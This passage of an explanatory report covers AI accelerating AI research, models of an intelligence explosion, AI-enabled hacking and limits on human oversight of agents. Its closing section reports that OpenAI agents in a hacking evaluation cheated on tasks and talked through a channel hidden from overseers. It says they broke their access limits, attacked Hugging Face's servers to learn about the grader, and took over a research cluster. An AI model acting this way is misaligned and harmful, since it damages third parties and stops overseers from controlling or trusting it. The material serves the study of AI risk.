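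The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that METR took no payment, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research have become harder to measure.

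Some readers of the report doubt that AI caused the change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) points out that OpenAI's models went through a very similar doubling in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that doubling, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 might be the same one-off gain arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, because it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump at the Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well.

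METR agrees that causes other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration. The dispute is over why progress is still fast a year later, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the parts that Anthropic removed. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement or withhold their own. It counts in METR's favour that it was not looking for this result. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

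If AI really has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have multiplied the researchers' work by considerably more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are about equally important, the work has to increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
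3. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so after months at the faster pace the researchers need still more help to keep it up. Cotra's rough total is 10 times.

In Greenblatt's model, a tenfold labour multiplier makes progress 3.2 times as fast. In Cotra's, it only doubles the speed, mainly because experiments carry more weight and ideas get harder to find. The result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement means little because the assumptions are so rough and the staff's figure is informal.

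### Three companies, three answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses OpenAI has published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The standard rules relating loss to compute would have suggested a slowdown.

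Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains later from reinforcement learning. A loss that falls seven times as fast therefore does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. The gains left out can be large. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

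The old rate may also have been unusually slow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described the model from that time in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep fall is mostly catch-up and should flatten out once the backlog is gone. There is less than a year of data after the break, which is too little to tell whether it will.

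Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

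Most of these findings can be true together because they cover different companies and periods and use different measures. Even two capability indexes can disagree. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. Google's two statements can also both be true. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research work to keep its pace, so AI could be supplying much of that work without any visible acceleration.

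Google's result rules out the simplest account, that a company's progress automatically speeds up when AI writes most of its code. Either Google gets less from its agents than Anthropic does, or Google's index missed a change, or Anthropic's doubling had more to do with something other than AI.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to think the effect could become large. He writes that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more chips) has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet some of these advanced the frontier. Greenblatt assumed that better software accounts for only two fifths of progress. If the true share were four fifths, tripling the labour in his model would raise the overall pace to 2.2 times the old rate instead of 1.6. However, Kaplan does not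 establish how much of the algorithmic progress came from AI, and he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Businesses and their workers

Outside the AI companies, many people still use AI rarely or not at all. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use it, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies see any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in its previous survey.

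So few people use AI heavily that even a large gain for each of them would hardly show in national productivity statistics, which divide output by hours worked. If the 16% of workers who use AI daily were otherwise average and each produced a quarter more, total output would rise by 4%. Spread over several years, that rise would be hard to tell apart from the normal ups and downs of productivity growth. Even if they all doubled their output, the multiplier for the whole workforce would be only 1.16. Profits are an imperfect guide too, because competition can lead firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices.

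The evidence thus supports a multiple in the thousands only for effort, and only as an estimate of what a company's chips could do if it used them all for its own projects. OpenAI has measured agent effort at about three times its researchers' own. For output, the better evidence suggests a single-digit multiple, perhaps two to four among Anthropic's researchers in the spring of 2026 and possibly more since. Gains are far larger on tasks that a computer can check. The multiple for progress remains unknown. Anthropic's doubling is the best estimate for any one company, but the evidence for AI's part in it is mostly secret, and Google found no speed-up.

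## Whether the multiplication feeds on itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the doubling could be a one-off gain or the first of many. The company's capability scores and the steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss can't settle this yet, because both possibilities would start the same way. The answer depends on a feedback loop in which agents do AI research that produces better agents, which can then do further research. Most other uses of AI, such as bookkeeping, lack this loop.

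The loop has three steps:

1. Agents do part of the research. They write training code, run experiments and look for ways to save compute.
2. The research yields a new model that can do more, or that does the same work with less compute.
3. The company puts the new model to work on research. If the model is cheaper to run, the same chips can run more copies. If it is more able, it can take over tasks that used to need a person.

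Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that such loops already exist in chip design, where engineers have long used better chips to design better chips. AI research would differ in how much of the work the technology does. If agents do a tenth of the research, better agents speed up only that tenth. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They concentrate on software because a company can put a new model to work almost at once, while hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

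I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) argues that it may not, because each improvement can be harder to find than the one before. If the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce, progress jumps once and then slows, giving institutions a chance to catch up. If the workforce grows faster, each advance comes sooner than the last and institutions fall further behind.

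### The growth model

Most attempts to work out which will happen use a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

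As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that agents do all of it, and that doubling software quality doubles the research labour that the same chips supply. L then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

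With λ = 1, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. That is about 0.89 times as long at r = 1.2 (β = 0.83) and about 1.35 times as long at r = 0.7 (β = 1.43).

These ratios compound quickly. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. If full automation suddenly cut that to one month, six doublings at r = 1.2 would take less than five months, and the sixth would take only 17 days. At r = 0.7, they would take 14 months, and by the sixth the pace would be back to about what it is today. Without automation, six doublings would take 27 months, so even a loop that slows down could deliver 27 months of progress in 14.

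Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from today's pace, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That result depends on λ being high enough that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) sets out the usual version of the model, in which duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. With λ = 1 and the same r, a tenfold pace would take about 23 months to reach. At r = 1.2 it would take about three years.

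### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) had its best data on computer chess, where it found an r of about 0.83, too low for an explosion. Its ranges for other areas were very wide, such as 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects several estimates from 2025, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds a new one. The ranges in the table do not all use the same confidence level.

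| Source | Based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

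Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that simply dividing the growth rate of results by the growth rate of effort probably overstated returns substantially in chess. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 comes from this kind of division, and it would fall below 1 if it were 7% lower.

Chan and colleagues add that the data come from years when compute was also growing fast, so researchers may have credited software with gains that needed more chips. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose value depends on the scale of training, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that would help equally at any scale. If a company had a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be much lower than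 its historical value. On a less pessimistic reading, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers looked for methods suited to larger computers because they expected to have them, and might find other methods if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and treat a more able researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Even if r is now well above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

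### More able agents and cheaper agents

In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore replaces the single measure of software quality with two: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of that work it does per unit of compute.

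An explosion needs agents to become both more able and cheaper fast enough. If they only get cheaper, the tasks that still need people eventually hold up the rest. If they only get more able, the same amount of computing power has to cover more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the growth in ability from METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. This gives a ratio of 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. For cost, the ratio is the 1.07 in the table.

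When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that cost is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower ratio in 80% of simulations. Cost is also the input researchers know least about, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. The model omits the possibility that AI might judge research directions better than any person, which would make an explosion more likely, and the need for chips to run experiments, which would make one less likely.

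Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They ask how much more research a company gets done for each point its models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A doubling of software efficiency has been worth about 4.5 points. If r is about 1, a 4.5-point gain has to roughly double the research effort to keep up the pace, or add about 15% a point. The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring is accurate, that is only about 9% a point.

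This is an average over more than a year, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. The 12-fold gain that staff reported in November would reach the threshold if Anthropic's models had gained at most about seven points since the spring. But even if these self-assessments are right, the gain in research is smaller than the gain in people's productivity, because research also needs chips.

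The loop could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Agents are best at improvements that a computer can check, such as making a program use its chips more fully. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that runs at 50% efficiency, so its speed can at most double. Once agents have made the easy gains, progress depends on parts of the work where they help less, such as designing a new kind of model.

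### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute on the final training runs for its products and the rest on experiments. A thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same chips.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour (L) and compute (C) have equal weight, then

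research output = [½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to 1 ÷ (½ ÷ L + ½ ÷ C). If L and C both start at 1, output is also 1. If labour then rises a thousandfold and compute stays the same, output rises only to 1 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.5), or just under 2. Even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2. The result depends heavily on σ, as the table shows.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output after a thousandfold rise in labour |
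|---|---|
| 0 (labour is useless without more compute) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour can readily replace compute, so limited compute need not prevent an intelligence explosion. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and puts σ close to zero. Both estimates rest on thin data, especially on research compute and wages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these results inconclusive.

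The two models differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues find evidence on both sides. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers already predict some results from very small ones, and agents could look for better prediction methods and for approaches that need less compute. More efficient training does not by itself remove the bottleneck, because it also lets developers train larger frontier models with the same compute, and if experiments have to keep pace with those models, they grow too.

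Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement, the pace of improvement would be "determined entirely by the availability of compute" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). If so, a fixed stock of chips would rule out unlimited acceleration, but the world's stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and AI companies can use their revenue to buy more.

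### How long each round takes

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, and when r is above 1, software quality reaches infinity on a definite date, which hardly anyone expects to happen. Ord shows that it could happen only if the time for one trip round the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year.

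A minimum generation time still allows very fast growth. Suppose three monthly rounds multiply a system's ability by 2, then 4, then 16. The total gain after three months would be 128-fold. Ord considers this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, the normal result of a strong loop.

Goldstein expects self-improving AI to shorten innovation "from months to literally seconds". That seems unlikely for whole new models, because training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Agents could make improvements faster by repeatedly retraining a finished model or changing the software around it, but nobody knows how much they could gain that way.

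### Growth in the whole economy

Some economists think a similar loop could run through the whole economy. AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) summarises the best-known result, which comes from a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, income per person becomes infinite in finite time if AI automates the production of ideas.

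Charles Jones has also made the case on the other side. With Christopher Tonetti, in *Past automation and future A.I.* (2026), he argues that "weak links" will tame the explosion. Producing most things takes many tasks that cannot easily replace each other, so the slowest tasks hold back the total. Tadepalli derives a formula for how much they do so in AI research, and the same mathematics applies to any work made up of such tasks. If machines do their share of the tasks in unlimited amounts and people concentrate on the rest, then

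maximum output = starting output ÷ (share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, this gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law, so output can grow 10-fold if people still do 10% of the tasks. At σ = 0.5, output can grow 100-fold if people do 10% of the tasks and 10,000-fold if they do 1%. These are large gains, but growth eventually stops unless people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking.

The two sides therefore differ in what they assume about automation. Growth can explode if machines eventually do every essential task, because no weak links remain, but not if people always have to do some fixed share. Tadepalli's model allows a middle case in which people always do some of the tasks, but their share shrinks fast enough for the acceleration to continue.

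Weak links are probably more common in the economy than in AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. A hospital needs nurses, and a builder has to wait for concrete to set. Politics can also hold growth back. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Carvalho thinks AI could even shrink the economy by concentrating wealth and power so much that institutions break down.

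Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate at first only in narrow areas where computers can check the results, such as software and mathematics. AI research could then explode while the economy grew at close to its usual rate, so a government that waited for a surge in economic growth before acting could miss the explosion.

### Strong and weak recursion

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, borrows Dean Ball's distinction between strong recursion, in which AI rapidly builds its own successors and progress breaks away, and weak recursion, in which AI helps people do research faster without an explosion. Leicht thinks weak recursion might already justify pacing, because progress could still outrun institutions, for example if passing a law takes longer than developing a new generation of models. The example with r = 0.7 supports his point about speed.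 But the case for pacing is less urgent under weak recursion, because progress would eventually slow by itself.

Some sceptics expect only the weak kind. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, thinks self-improvement is real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but no runaway acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The planned sale is a good reason to check the company's own figures carefully, but it has no bearing on whether r is above 1.

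Forecasts differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) sharply shortened the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so an error in that estimate would undermine the forecast.

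Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey on whether the growth of effective compute (chips and better software combined) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

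The gap exists partly because the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and most of the year's mathematical results. The milestones also differ. AI could replace the best AI researchers in 2027 and still take years to reach the panel's milestone, because it would not reach that milestone while good professionals still did better in even one office occupation.

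## How abundant AI work could lead to attacks or loss of control

An agent can be dangerous without matching good professionals in every occupation. By late 2026, for example, the best agents were good at breaking into computer networks. Abundant expert work by AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse, in which people direct agents to do harm, or through loss of control, in which agents do harm that nobody asked for and people fail to stop them in time.

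### Attacks without accomplices

Most people with the skills to do great harm don't want to, and this has prevented many attacks that were technically possible. Anyone planning a large attack has had to recruit specialists, and each might refuse or go to the police. If every member of a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 5% for a plot of five people and 87% for a plot of 200. Someone who replaces 195 of the 200 people with AI agents gets the labour of the large plot with nearly the secrecy of the small one. The same change would help a small group that wanted to seize power.

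Agents can still refuse harmful requests, because developers train their models to do so. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to seek forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a criminal can keep trying, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, whereas a criminal who persuades one human specialist still has to persuade the next. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts it considers risky.

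Nobody can monitor an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download it and run it privately. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that in 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability, and it later found a narrower gap. A safeguard on the best models may therefore delay misuse of a given ability by only a few months.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing what they want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A catastrophe through misuse would therefore still require someone who wants one. It would also require a capable model without working safeguards, agents that can carry out an attack from start to finish, and weak defences around something that many people depend on.

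### A simulated company network

The best evidence that agents can carry out a whole attack comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing. The institute's earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network had stronger security and no planted path. Both Astra models still broke in without human help on every run they completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

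*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, at medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test networks. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

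The conditions were easier than in a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may be the most important difference, because the NCSC describes the AI attack tools now in circulation as noisy and easy to detect. Defenders have plenty of time to cut off an agent that sets off alarms for 15 hours.

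Still, at $168 an attempt, a criminal group with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 attempts and could profit even if almost all of them failed. The group would first need a comparable model with its safeguards off, which is the harder part for now.

The institute said its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, suggests that the ability has limits. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

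### When attackers and defenders both have more agents

Defenders can run thousands of agents too, so more AI work doesn't necessarily help attackers on balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more, using simple models in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much both have invested. In its models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

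A small example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with the same probability *p*, independently of each other. Defenders fix all the flaws they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed, which on average number

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attackers know | Chance of at least one |
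|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

At first, more searching mostly turns up flaws that the other side has not found, which helps attackers. Past 50%, the defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find. But if a single flaw is enough for a break-in, the last column matters more than the middle one, and defenders are safe only when they find almost every flaw.

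Even when defenders find a flaw, computers stay vulnerable until their owners install the fix. If a company's machines are missing a tenth of the fixes, attackers who find 99% of the flaws can use about 11 of them there instead of one. New code also adds flaws. If agents write eight times as much code with the same density of flaws, the numbers in the middle column all rise eightfold.

The example leaves out defenders' chance to search for flaws first. Searching first is a large advantage for either side, because both will tend to find the same flaws if they use the same AI model. This is a good reason to give defenders a new model before the public gets it. Idaho National Laboratory describes one such effort, Project Glasswing, as an emergency coalition that had to respond to a new model's abilities before the model was released.

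Biology may not follow the same pattern. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to people. AI can shorten the design stage much more than the later ones. Defenders also can't search a human body for weaknesses and remove them in advance, so extra investment may never make them safe. Better ventilation, protective equipment and early detection work against many diseases at once, but they require construction and manufacturing, which AI agents speed up less than they speed up research.

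On the other hand, a biological attack requires materials and skilled laboratory work, so agents that only give advice do less to remove the limits on such attacks than on hacking. The biological danger will therefore probably arrive more slowly but be harder to defend against.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that new technologies often shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Part of the evidence is that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that this stability is interesting but objects that deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, greatly favour the attacker but have killed few people since 1945, largely because governments fear retaliation. That fear would do less to restrain an attacker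 whom nobody can identify.

### Whether defenders kept up in 2026

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. Defenders moved first, and by late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, while officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

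Three weeks later, however, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors of the economy. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. But none of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC thought standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

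Defenders seem to have been good at finding flaws but slow to fix them, which makes sense if the slow step is getting thousands of organisations to install fixes and protect their passwords. The NCSC published no figures, so we can't judge the size of the rise. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet reliable enough. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, but an agent reconfiguring a hospital's network could accidentally shut down the hospital's equipment.

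Some of the most exposed organisations have little incentive to improve their security. Idaho National Laboratory points out that energy, water and healthcare companies save money by connecting their systems, while the benefit of security is hard to measure until something goes wrong. AI agents could make this work cheaper, but someone would still have to decide to pay for it.

### How much agent work people can supervise

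For loss of control to cause a catastrophe, AI agents would have to pursue something their developers did not intend, obtain access that nobody gave them, and continue long enough to do severe harm. This could happen even if nobody wanted it. People can stop it only if they notice in time.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents around the clock and employs ten people to review their work. The agents work 24,000 hours a day and the reviewers 80, so there are 300 agent-hours for every reviewer-hour. An agent running at 60 tokens a second writes about 162,000 words an hour, and a person reading 240 words a minute gets through 14,400. The share that the reviewers can read is then

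(80 × 14,400) ÷ (24,000 × 162,000) = 0.03%

The company would need 33,750 reviewers to read everything its agents write. Real agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to run, but even if they wrote only a tenth as much, ten reviewers could read just 0.3% of it.

AI companies oversee agents much as managers oversee employees, by checking results and limiting access rather than reading every word. They also use other AI models to monitor the agents and flag suspicious passages. In this example, if the monitor flags one passage in a thousand, reviewers still get more than three times as much text as they can read. Flagging fewer passages would leave them less to read, but the monitor would miss more suspicious ones.

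Speed adds to the problem. Since the summer, OpenAI has expected staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is quick for a human team, but 1,000 agents do 500 hours of work in that time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke through the limits on their access while no monitor was watching them. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

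*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents began working together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them separate from one another. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place to leave messages that others could read. Within five days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the group useful information.

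About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Most agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they expected the grader to check their method. They were looking for clues about the grader in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions and that the agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its released software. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

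Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face. In its first statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that sources told Reuters the company did not know until Hugging Face published a blog post about the attack. OpenAI's August account fits the sources' version better. In it, OpenAI says that the first security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's post, and that it made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI also admits that in late May an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but says the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

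The agents' motive is also in dispute. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly sought information about the grader, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would stop an agent from copying them but not from trying to deceive the grader.

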